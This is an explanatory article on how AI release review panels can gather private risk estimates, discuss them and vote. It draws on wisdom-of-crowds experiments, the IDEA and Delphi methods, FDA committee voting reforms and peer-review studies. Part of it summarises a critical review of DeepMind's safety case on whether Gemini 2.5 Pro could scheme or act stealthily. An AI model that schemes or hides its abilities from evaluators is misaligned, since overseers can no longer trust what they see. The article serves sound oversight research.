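6. split up to weigh the test results, check the cited literature and look for counterexamples
7. wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the safety case.

Taken together, the members' first notes from reading alone already contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of these problems.

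The notes were useful again at the end, when the team compared them with its finished analysis and found a few significant points it had never developed. One was that DeepMind had treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part. Without notes written before the group work, the team could easily have forgotten these points.

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to judge the remaining risk before reading the developer's judgment of it. Ideally, reviewers would also decide which parts of the argument are weakest before learning which parts the developer is least sure about. Barrett and colleagues believe that assessing individually and then discussing as a group produces more varied ideas while keeping the benefits of working together.

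They base this advice on experience ("We feel") and did not compare their team with others that discussed the same file before reading it alone. Their own project did not fully follow the advice. DeepMind's paper gave no figure for the remaining risk, so there was no official estimate to hold back. The members had also read DeepMind's argument before they brainstormed about routes to harm, so it may have influenced them.

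The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter developers' tendency to look for evidence that supports their own argument. This is reasonable for a critic, but the many faults they found may be due as much to their attitude as to the order in which they worked. A release panel that has to estimate a probability would need to correct for this strictness.

### Private estimates and discussion in experiments

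Psychologists have tested private estimates and discussion using questions with known answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each person made five rounds of estimates. Between rounds, they received a summary of the group's estimates for some questions, every estimate for others, and no new information for the rest.

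Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's estimates made participants' own estimates more alike without making the group more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the true value ended up nearer its edge, which made the group a less reliable guide. Participants also became more confident, even though their accuracy had not improved.

In a hypothetical panel, five reviewers put the chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 per cent. The correct figure is 30 per cent. After seeing all the estimates, each reviewer moves halfway towards the median of 20.

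| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (per cent) | 5, 10, 20, 30, 35 | 12.5, 15, 20, 25, 27.5 |
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| Average error of the individual reviewers | 12 points | 10 points |
| Is the correct figure within the range? | Yes | No |

The panel's median is as wrong as before, but the typical reviewer's estimate is more accurate. A decision-maker who received only the second set of estimates would see no sign that the risk might be as high as 30 per cent.

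Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found a more favourable result. They suspected that Lorenz's participants had needed one another's reasons as well as their estimates. Students answered 16 questions alone, discussed each one in an online chat for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and then answered privately again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any.

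But those comparisons measured individuals' errors, which can shrink when everybody moves towards the middle, as in the invented panel. Gürçay and colleagues proposed a model in which people move this way by averaging their first estimate with the group's median. Their results are good evidence that discussion helps the typical member, but weaker evidence that it improves the panel's combined estimate, which is what a company would use.

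Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) measured combined estimates in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people privately answered eight general-knowledge questions, including one about the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again in private.

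The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 private first estimates. On questions that the groups had not discussed, answering a second time reduced the error of the average by less than 3 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from discussion rather than from a second chance to think.

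A release panel, however, is usually a single group, and one group's agreed answer was not detectably better than the average of five people's private first estimates. The large gain came from combining the answers of several groups. Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but moved the groups further apart, so their errors could cancel. To copy this, a company would need about 20 people in four separate panels for each release.

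Another finding is useful even to a company with only one panel. Averages of the private estimates people made after the discussion were more accurate overall than averages of the groups' agreed answers, though the difference varied between questions. This supports having reviewers write a second private estimate after the meeting instead of agreeing on one number.

The benefit of discussion also depends on the group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 people. They concluded that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how the first estimates are distributed and how much a few people dominate the influence. An organiser who has collected private estimates can at least see their distribution before the meeting.

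In Gürçay's and Navajas's experiments, everyone wrote a private estimate before any discussion, so the results show the effect of adding discussion but not whether writing estimates first improves it. Better evidence on that comes from the Delphi method, in which a moderator collects private estimates and reasons, circulates them without names, and asks people to revise their estimates, often several times. According to Gürçay and colleagues, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied with them in two. But Delphi groups also differ from ordinary meetings in other ways, such as anonymity, so the private first estimate may explain only part of their advantage.

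### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi that allows open discussion. Experts study the question and each make a private estimate. They then see the group's estimates, discuss the differences, and make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts do not have to agree.

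Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. For each quantity, participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. Earlier research had found that asking for these four numbers reduces overconfidence.

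Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate and 8 became less so. Six of the eight groups also improved, but by less than the individuals did, with a median gain of 4 per cent of the range of accuracy scores. The researchers had no control group that revised its estimates without feedback or discussion, so they could not show that the discussion caused the improvement.

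Some of the largest gains came from correcting mistakes. One participant entered 60 for the starfish question and changed it to 0.6 during the discussion. On a release panel, a misreading that large could decide the result, and the panel would probably miss it if members only voted yes or no.

Hemming and colleagues also combined the estimates of all 58 people and found the result no more accurate than that of an average group of five to nine. The formula for the effective number predicts that accuracy will level off in this way when people's errors are correlated, although the study did not measure ρ. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict who would be accurate, so an organiser should be cautious about giving extra weight to the most senior reviewer's estimate.

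Peer review is closer to a release panel's work than starfish forecasts are, because reviewers also have to decide how far to trust results that somebody else has written up. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, proposes that journal reviewers use the protocol to judge papers. It reports that groups using a similar procedure have accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could replicate.

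### Structured estimates of AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI risks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour online workshop on AI and cybercrime. They told experts that a criminal group would have a 25 per cent chance of creating and deploying working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance if it had a model that could solve a particular hacking task. For each of five tasks, they had 7.5 minutes to read about the task and privately write an estimate with a reason, 5 minutes for discussion and 2.5 minutes to revise their estimates.

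The average estimates were 30 to 35 per cent for the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent for a future model that could solve the hardest tasks. The experts disagreed widely. The researchers left out two people's answers after confirming in conversation that both had misunderstood the question. IDEA's discussion stage is supposed to catch such misunderstandings, but five minutes was apparently too short.

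A larger project later that year, reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), collected estimates from nine cybersecurity experts before and after a moderated discussion. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the AI's assumed abilities grew. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but argued that publishing numbers is still useful because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree. A release panel could use its members' estimates in the same way.

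*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which every expert receives the complete risk model and writes a reason for each estimate. The organisers use the median of the first estimates, which limits the effect of extreme answers, and focus the discussion on the main disagreements. Nobody has to change their estimate after the discussion.

The method can also work with far more people than a release panel would have. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Apart from giving their overall concern, participants rated only the types of risk they knew about. A release panel could similarly let members skip questions, provided the record shows how many people answered each one.

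Because expert time is scarce, some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In the project with nine experts, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but often predicted that AI would increase attacks and damage by less. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were biased upwards. A company could use simulated experts to find questions that its reviewers have missed, but it would be hard to justify counting them as additional reviewers, because AI judges from different developers can still make the same errors.

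### Scoring separate aspects before the verdict

A single reviewer's judgments can also influence one another. A reviewer impressed by a model's low score on a dangerous task may read the rest of the file generously, so their opinions on the test design and the safeguards add little to their first impression.

In 2019 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed the mediating assessments protocol to reduce bias in strategic business decisions. The decision-makers list the important aspects in advance, score each one separately on the evidence about it, and use intuition to form an overall view only after all the scores are complete. The protocol draws on research showing that job interviewers who rate candidates on separate, predefined qualities predict performance better than those who rely on a general impression. Nobody appears to have tested the protocol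 on AI release decisions.

Barrett and colleagues' review suggests which aspects to assess when part of a safety case relies on tests. They asked whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model had clearly performed poorly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. A single score for the stealth evidence would have hidden this difference.

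Taking the average of the scores would be a mistake when an argument needs every part to hold. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that the tests measure the right ability. If they do, she is 80 per cent sure that the model performed poorly for lack of ability, and if that is also true, 60 per cent sure that the result would carry over to real use. The average is 77 per cent, but the probability that the whole argument holds is

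0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 43 per cent

If the argument fails, there could still be other reasons to think the model is safe. The panel can use the calculation to see how much this argument can support and which part most needs better evidence.

### A procedure for a release panel

The following procedure combines IDEA with the advice from the DeepMind review and the separate scoring of aspects. Nobody has tested the whole combination. The procedure needs a secretary who has no vote and does not report to the team that built the model.

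1. **List the dangers.** Before opening the file, each reviewer spends half an hour writing down ways in which the model could cause severe harm. They send the list to the secretary.
2. **Read the evidence.** Every reviewer receives the same material: a description of the model and its tools, the test designs, the results, sample records of the model's behaviour, known failures and any outside reports. The secretary also lists what the company has withheld. The company's own conclusion and risk rating go in a separate document, which reviewers do not yet receive.
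3. **Score the aspects.** Working alone, each reviewer scores the aspects that the panel agreed on in advance and writes a sentence or two of reasons for each.
4. **Estimate the risk.** For each question on the ballot, the reviewer then gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and a level of confidence. They also name their most serious doubt and say what evidence would change their mind.
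5. **Lock the form.** The reviewer submits it to the secretary, who records the time. From then on, the reviewer can add a correction but cannot alter or delete the original. Nobody sees another form until all of them are in, just as in a simultaneous vote.
6. **Read the company's conclusion.** The reviewers now receive the second document and record whether it changes their estimates, and why.
7. **Share the results.** The secretary sends everyone all the estimates and reasons, without names, along with the combined list of dangers. If an answer suggests that the question was unclear, the secretary sends the same clarification to everyone.
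8. **Discuss the differences.** The panel concentrates on the widest disagreements and on dangers that the file does not address. It does not try to reach a consensus.
9. **Estimate again in private.** Each reviewer submits a second form with reasons for any changes. The secretary gives the decision-maker the median and the full range from both rounds.

The sixth step takes little effort and may be informative. If reviewers' estimates fall sharply whenever they read the company's conclusion, either the conclusion contains good arguments or the reviewers are deferring to it. Their written reasons should help show which.

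In the seventh step, the secretary could send only the average estimate. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that seeing an average improved people's accuracy about as much as seeing every estimate. But a release panel has a separate reason to share every estimate, because an average of 20 per cent would hide the fact that one reviewer put the risk at 60 per cent.

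Assessments in the IDEA protocol are normally anonymous. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to identify emerging issues in bioengineering, and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. Anonymity is harder to maintain on a small panel. If only one of six members is a virologist, everyone will recognise her comments on a laboratory result. The secretary can still hide who gave which number, and should keep the named forms so that someone can later compare them with what happened.

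### Missing evidence and short deadlines

Reviewers who work alone on the same file will all miss what the developer left out. DeepMind's argument, for example, relied on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues countered with the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike issued in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. They drew the example from their own knowledge and research, and all six members of a panel that considered only the developer's evidence could have overlooked it.

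The first step of the procedure can reduce this problem. Suppose each of six reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of a danger that the file omits. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them will do so is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 per cent

As an invented example, suppose a panel has six reviewers, and reading the file first directs their attention away from a problem. If this lowers each reviewer's chance of noticing the problem to 5 per cent, and those chances are independent, the panel's chance falls to about 26 per cent. Company employees may also share assumptions about which dangers matter before they read the file. Outside reviewers with different experience would help, as would letting some reviewers run their own tests on the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving reviewers access for such tests where possible.

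Employees may also have used the model for weeks and heard colleagues' opinions of it before the file arrives. The secretary can ask them to note on the form what they have heard, but cannot undo its influence.

Time is the other constraint. The DeepMind review took three months and the Great Barrier Reef study took five weeks. Hemming and colleagues thought a two-day workshop could replace most of their process. Barrett and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI developers want quick reviews, but leave open whether a faster version of their own review would work. A company could save time by having the panel agree on the aspects and list the dangers while the tests are still running.

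Once a reviewer has read the file, writing a first estimate takes only minutes, so a tight deadline is a poor reason to skip it. Reading the file is harder to shorten. If all six reviewers have time only for the developer's summary, their private estimates will share any errors it contains. The secretary could instead ask each pair of reviewers to read a different third of the evidence in full and report on it to the others, but then only two people would check each third.

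## Discussing and voting: speaking order, secrecy and the decision rule

Once reviewers have written down their private estimates, they meet to discuss the evidence and then vote. In the meeting they can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also persuade one another to make the same mistake. Depending on the rule for counting votes, the same five opinions can lead to a release being approved or blocked.

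### What discussion does to a panel

A company puts a virologist, a security engineer and a policy specialist on the same panel because each knows things that the others don't, but in meetings people tend to talk about what everybody already knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the strongest candidate. When each member had read only some of that candidate's good points, fewer than a quarter of the groups did, although the members could have pooled all the facts by talking.

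Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each of six reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. The chance that a fact comes up is

- 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 per cent if all six know it
- 20 per cent if only one does.

The most important fact may be one that only a single reviewer knows, such as that the testing software kept crashing on the hardest tasks. Before anyone gives a verdict, the chair could ask each reviewer for something relevant that is not in the file.

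Discussion can also move a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied over 500 mock juries of six, drawn from more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The jurors considered lawsuits against companies and privately judged how severe the punishment should be, on a scale or in dollars, before each jury had to agree on a verdict. On the scale, juries moved further in the direction their members had initially favoured, whether severe or lenient. Dollar awards usually rose, and 27 per cent of juries awarded at least as much as their harshest member had wanted before the discussion.

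A panel whose members are all fairly sure that a model is safe could likewise leave the meeting almost certain, without having seen any new evidence. One explanation for the rise in dollar awards is that jurors find it easier to argue for a harsher punishment than for a lighter one. Inside an AI company, the easier argument may be that a delay will lose customers, but nobody has tested this.

Cancelling the meeting would probably do more harm than good. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modelled how members of US drug and device committees learn from questioning the people who present the evidence. They estimated that without this questioning, the chance of a correct recommendation would fall by more than 10 percentage points in eight of 15 committees. The estimate relies on a model because nobody observed these committees voting without discussion, and it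 covers presenters' answers rather than arguments among members. Members had received the research beforehand, so the estimate suggests that a panel that only reads the file would miss a lot of useful information.

### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until the summer of 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees normally voted aloud, one after another. The chair picked someone to start, and each member announced and explained their vote before the next one spoke. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a member whom the chair called on first at a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

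After the manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004, critics accused the FDA of being too accommodating towards drug companies. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, describe a common suspicion that committee members went along with one another and that this helped the industry. The many unanimous votes added to this suspicion. Of the 38 votes Urfalino and Costa examined from the two and a half years before the reform, 17 were unanimous.

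From about 1 August 2007, committee members voted simultaneously, at first often by raising their hands and later by pressing electronic buttons. They stated their votes for the record and explained them only after the count.

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) describes two problems with voting in sequence. Later voters might follow a trend, perhaps without noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. A remark during the vote might also change the meaning of the question, so that the last members answer a different question from the one the first members answered. The second problem can occur even if every member votes independently.

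The guidance does not bind the committees. *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, a Federation of American Scientists report based on 2024 interviews with 30 current and former members, still called on the FDA to eliminate sequential voting.

### How often members follow earlier voters

Herding is difficult to detect because members who vote alike may have read the evidence in the same way. Newham and Midjord used the 2007 change in voting procedure to distinguish herding from shared readings of the evidence. In their data, which covered 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014, members were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when they voted in turn and 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously.

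In the statistical model, some members rely only on their own assessment, while others also consider the votes before theirs. The model uses the simultaneous votes to estimate how much members agree when they have nobody to follow. It uses the exact order of yes and no votes in the earlier period to estimate how much following others added to that agreement.

Newham and Midjord estimated that around half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. About 9 per cent of sequential votes were actual herd votes, which the member would have cast differently alone. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones, at 55 per cent compared with 38 per cent. A virologist who joins a release panel for a single model might therefore be particularly likely to follow the earlier votes if she votes last.

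A few herd votes can produce many unanimous results. In the researchers' simulations of committees with no initial lean, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9 to 25 per cent. This could matter to whoever receives the advice. The FDA followed 97.4 per cent of unanimous recommendations but 81.8 per cent of majority ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*.

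Following others can be perfectly reasonable for each member and still bad for the committee. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and each member's own reading of the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, which is close to Newham and Midjord's estimate. The first two members vote yes, but the third reads the evidence as a no. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the drug is good by 4, and her own reading divides them by 4, so the odds are

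4 × 4 / 4 = 4 to 1 in favour

The third member votes yes, but the fourth member learns nothing from her vote because she would have voted yes whatever she thought. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. A seven-member committee that reasons this way will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent if the members vote simultaneously on their own readings and the majority decides.

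Neither this example nor Newham and Midjord's model includes a discussion before the vote. If members discussed the evidence differently after 2007, some of the change attributed to herding in the model could have come from the discussion.

### Broader discussion and fewer safety problems

Someone who expects to vote late can stay quiet during the discussion, because the earlier voters will explain their views anyway. When everyone votes at once, members have to find out before the vote what the others know. The Management Science study tested this idea on the transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, which included votes on 1,091 questions.

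A program measured the breadth of each discussion by placing words on a kind of map, with words of similar meaning close together. A discussion that covers more subjects spreads over more of the map. Discussions became noticeably broader after 2007. Speaking time was also more evenly spread, and the share of questions that members addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent.

The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for differences in products, members and question wording, the fall was smaller, from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent. They attributed 52.5 per cent of this adjusted fall to broader discussion.

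The remaining effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it was nearly as large as the effect through discussion, so herding may also have played a part. A company that changes its voting method could benefit in both ways, since members would have more reason to question one another and no earlier votes to follow.

The researchers also checked what happened to 215 drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. The table shows how many later had problems. A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning on a drug's label.

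| After approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Received a stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67 per cent of drugs for approval before the change and 72 per cent after it, so they did not get these results by turning down more drugs.

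Newer drugs have had less time to be withdrawn or given warnings, so the researchers also ran an analysis that adjusted for time on the market. Only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant in that analysis. Withdrawals also appeared to fall and stronger warnings appeared to become more common, but both estimates were very imprecise. The evidence that simultaneous voting led to safer recommendations therefore comes mainly from 20 drugs with new warnings.

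### What else changed around 2007

All the FDA's committees adopted the new procedure at the same time, so the researchers could not compare them with committees that kept the old one. Anything else that changed around 2007 could have caused part of the difference.

The agency was also tightening its rules on members' financial ties and had issued draft limits in March 2007, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007). The researchers adjusted for the value of members' conflicts and for the mix of members. They also repeated the analysis with only the three years on either side of the change, with meetings under the same chair, and with committees in which at least three-quarters of the experts had served both before and after. The findings held in each case, so a change of personnel is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

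A change in how chairs ran meetings is harder to rule out. The FDA guidance that recommended simultaneous voting also recommended clearer questions and thorough briefing papers, and it advised chairs to seek every member's views before the vote so that nobody raised an important concern only afterwards. Chairs who followed this advice might have broadened the discussion even if members had kept voting in turn. The final guidance appeared a year after simultaneous voting began, but chairs could have adopted the advice earlier.

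The kinds of drugs that committees reviewed may also have changed. In August 2008 the FDA also published its *Draft Guidance for the Public and the Food and Drug Administration Staff* on when to consult a committee. If staff began to send more contentious drugs to committees, unanimous votes would have become rarer under any voting method.

The committees may have become better at spotting dangers in time, but the fall in later warnings has another possible explanation. The FDA, more cautious after Vioxx, may have become quicker to add boxed warnings at approval, which would have left fewer dangerous drugs to receive their first warning later. Among the drugs in the table, 39 per cent from the earlier period already had a boxed warning at approval, compared with 53 per cent from the later period.

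These doubts matter less for a release panel because simultaneous voting takes only a few minutes, and nobody has shown that it makes recommendations worse. A chair who wants the full benefit should also follow the advice on encouraging everyone to speak, because the study cannot show how much the voting method would help without it.

### Who speaks first

Even when panel members vote simultaneously, they hear each other speak first. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied speaking order at meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were significantly more likely to end up in the minority. This was true both when members voted in turn and when they voted simultaneously, as they did at some of these meetings even before the 2007 reform.

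If later speakers had followed earlier ones, they should have been in the minority less often. But Broniatowski and Magee included only votes on which somebody dissented, which left out the unanimous votes, where any herding would have been most complete. Early speakers may also have framed the debate and won over most of the panel, leaving the last speakers to disagree alone. The speaking order depended on where members sat, and the researchers did not assign seats at random, so people in the later seats may have differed from the start.

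*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) avoided that problem by randomly varying who spoke first. The researchers worked with ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference whose reviewers score papers alone and then discuss them online. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the most critical one to contribute. For another 789 papers, they reversed the order.

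The requests worked, although reviewers could ignore them. The reviewers who opened discussions had given the papers an average score of 4.0 out of 6 in the favourable group and 2.8 in the critical group. If the first speaker had swayed the others, the conference should have accepted more papers from the favourable group, but it accepted 21 per cent of them and 25 per cent of those in the critical group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about 1 percentage point from a favourable opener.

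But reviewers did influence one another. Their scores moved closer together in both groups, while the average stayed almost the same. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of noise in peer review, interprets this as reviewers adjusting to each other rather than deferring to the most outspoken one.

The ICML reviewers had already written independent reviews, which may have made them harder to sway. A panel that starts with discussion could be more influenced by its first speaker. Stelmakh and colleagues also note that in some earlier experiments that did find an effect, the first speakers had volunteered. An assertive vice-president who always opens the discussion may have more influence than a reviewer who was asked by email to open it. The chair of a release panel can draw the speaking order by lot and give her own view last.

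### When reviewers see one another's scores

Reviewers may react more strongly to criticism than to praise. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues ran experiments in two grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. After scoring a project, each evaluator saw scores attributed to other reviewers, which the experimenters had randomly set higher or lower than the evaluator's own. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. Those who saw lower scores also paid more attention to a project's weaknesses.

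A release panel might therefore become stricter when its members see one another's estimates, which would partly offset their financial interest in a release. The panel would not necessarily become more accurate, because the experimenters varied the scores without regard to the projects' quality.

At ICLR, another machine learning conference, the scores that changed mostly moved in the opposite direction. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after authors replied to their reviewers. In 2025, reviewers raised 23 per cent of their scores and lowered only 1 per cent. Disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10 per cent over the two years studied. Reviewers could see the authors' replies and one another's scores, and the study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effects of the two.

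Researchers naturally argue for accepting their own papers. On a release panel, the team that built the model could similarly answer every doubt, while nobody with equal knowledge challenges the reassuring claims. Some of the team's answers will correct real misunderstandings. To keep the exchange balanced, the chair could ask a second person who knows the tests well to look for faults in the team's replies.

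Closer agreement after a discussion does not show that reviewers have found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study in which pairs of doctors reviewed the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two doctors in each pair agree more with each other, but not with doctors in other pairs. If discussion had moved the pairs toward the right answer, it should also have moved them closer to one another.

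Discussion does not remove all disagreement either. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) covers panels that rank proposals to use a large telescope. Even after discussion, if one reviewer placed a proposal in the top tenth, another reviewer had only a 34 per cent chance of doing the same.

### How many objections should block a release

Suppose that five reviewers judge a model independently. Each one objects to an unsafe model 70 per cent of the time and to a safe model 20 per cent of the time. If the company requires a majority of objections to block a release, the panel blocks an unsafe model with probability

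10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84 per cent

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five objections. The same formula with 0.2 and 0.8 gives a 6 per cent chance of blocking a safe model. If a single objection is enough to block, the panel approves a model only when all five members approve, so it blocks 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8 per cent of unsafe models and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent of safe ones.

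| Objections needed to block | Unsafe models blocked (per cent) | Safe models blocked (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any reviewer has a veto) | 99.8 | 67 |
| 2 | 97 | 26 |
| 3 (majority) | 84 | 6 |
| 4 | 53 | 0.7 |
| 5 (all must object) | 17 | 0.03 |

The best rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how much worse it is to release one than to hold back a safe one. If one model in ten is unsafe, requiring two objections instead of three makes sense when a wrong release is at least 14 times as bad as a wrong block. Giving every reviewer a veto makes sense only when it is at least 130 times as bad. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the ratio may be well above 130. How bad a wrong block is also depends on what happens to the blocked model, since a two-week pause for more tests does much less harm than abandoning it.

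These figures assume that reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but reviewers can share a blind spot. For example, the file might omit the crucial danger for one unsafe model in five, so that nobody objects to those models. If each reviewer catches 87.5 per cent of the other unsafe models, each still catches 70 per cent overall. But a single veto now blocks only 80 per cent of unsafe models, and a majority blocks 79 per cent. The veto therefore adds almost no protection, yet it still blocks 67 per cent of safe models if reviewers' mistakes about those remain unrelated.

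A company could also give each specialist a veto only within their own field, so that the virologist could block a release over biological risks but not over cybersecurity. This would prevent four colleagues who understand the laboratory results less well from outvoting her. However, anyone who wanted the release approved would know whom to pressure.

### Why a veto may protect less than it seems

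Reviewers might vote differently under different decision rules. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that juries that must be unanimous to convict could convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority. Their reasoning also applies to a panel that must be unanimous to release a model.

Under such a rule, a reviewer's objection changes the result only if all four of her colleagues approve. A strategic reviewer therefore asks what she would believe in that case. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe and that she finds the evidence worrying. Judging by her own reading alone, she would put the chance that the model is unsafe at

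(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 28 per cent

If four colleagues have honestly judged the model safe, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴) / (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.8 per cent

She might therefore approve the model despite her worries. But if her colleagues reason the same way, she can learn little from their approvals about what they think, and she should go back to trusting her own reading. The theory predicts a balance in which worried reviewers object only some of the time.

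If the reviewers would release a model with up to a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, worried reviewers in this example object about half the time. The veto then blocks only 87 per cent of unsafe models, and still blocks 40 per cent of safe ones. Under majority rule, the same reviewers have no reason to vote against their own readings, so the panel blocks 84 per cent of unsafe models and 6 per cent of safe ones, as before. The veto would raise the share of unsafe models blocked by about 4 percentage points, and would block nearly seven times as many safe models.

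Real people follow this logic only in part. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested it on small laboratory juries in 2000. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. But the juries made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

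The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't know one another's views when they vote. If they have already compared estimates and reasons, a worried reviewer doesn't have to guess what her colleagues think. She may still give way because she doubts herself or doesn't want to be the only one to stop a release. Requiring two objections to stop a release would relieve her of some of that responsibility, since no one could stop it alone.

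### Secret and named votes

The FDA decided against secret ballots because it wants the public to know which expert holds which opinion. Urfalino and Costa found that almost nobody questioned this, including the agency's critics. They explained this with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's distinction between two kinds of interest a voter may have in the result. Some interests affect voters only if others learn how they voted, as when a company might punish them for a no. Secrecy removes that pressure. But it has no effect on interests that don't depend on others knowing the vote, such as owning shares that will rise after a yes, and it prevents outsiders from noticing that shareholders vote differently.

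Urfalino and Costa thought that doctors' ties to drug companies mostly work like shared interests, which favours named votes. Members of an internal release panel may have a similar interest if they own shares in the company, but they may also fear losing their seat or their next promotion if the chief executive learns that they objected. A secret vote would protect them from that threat but would not remove their financial interest.

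The choice between open and secret voting also depends on who is watching. Bentham preferred open voting when public opinion would hold voters to their duty, and secret voting when voters had more to fear from powerful individuals. An FDA committee votes in front of patients, journalists and consumer groups, many of whom are watching for leniency towards the industry. If a release panel votes by name inside the company, the only people who see how each member voted may be the managers waiting to launch the model.

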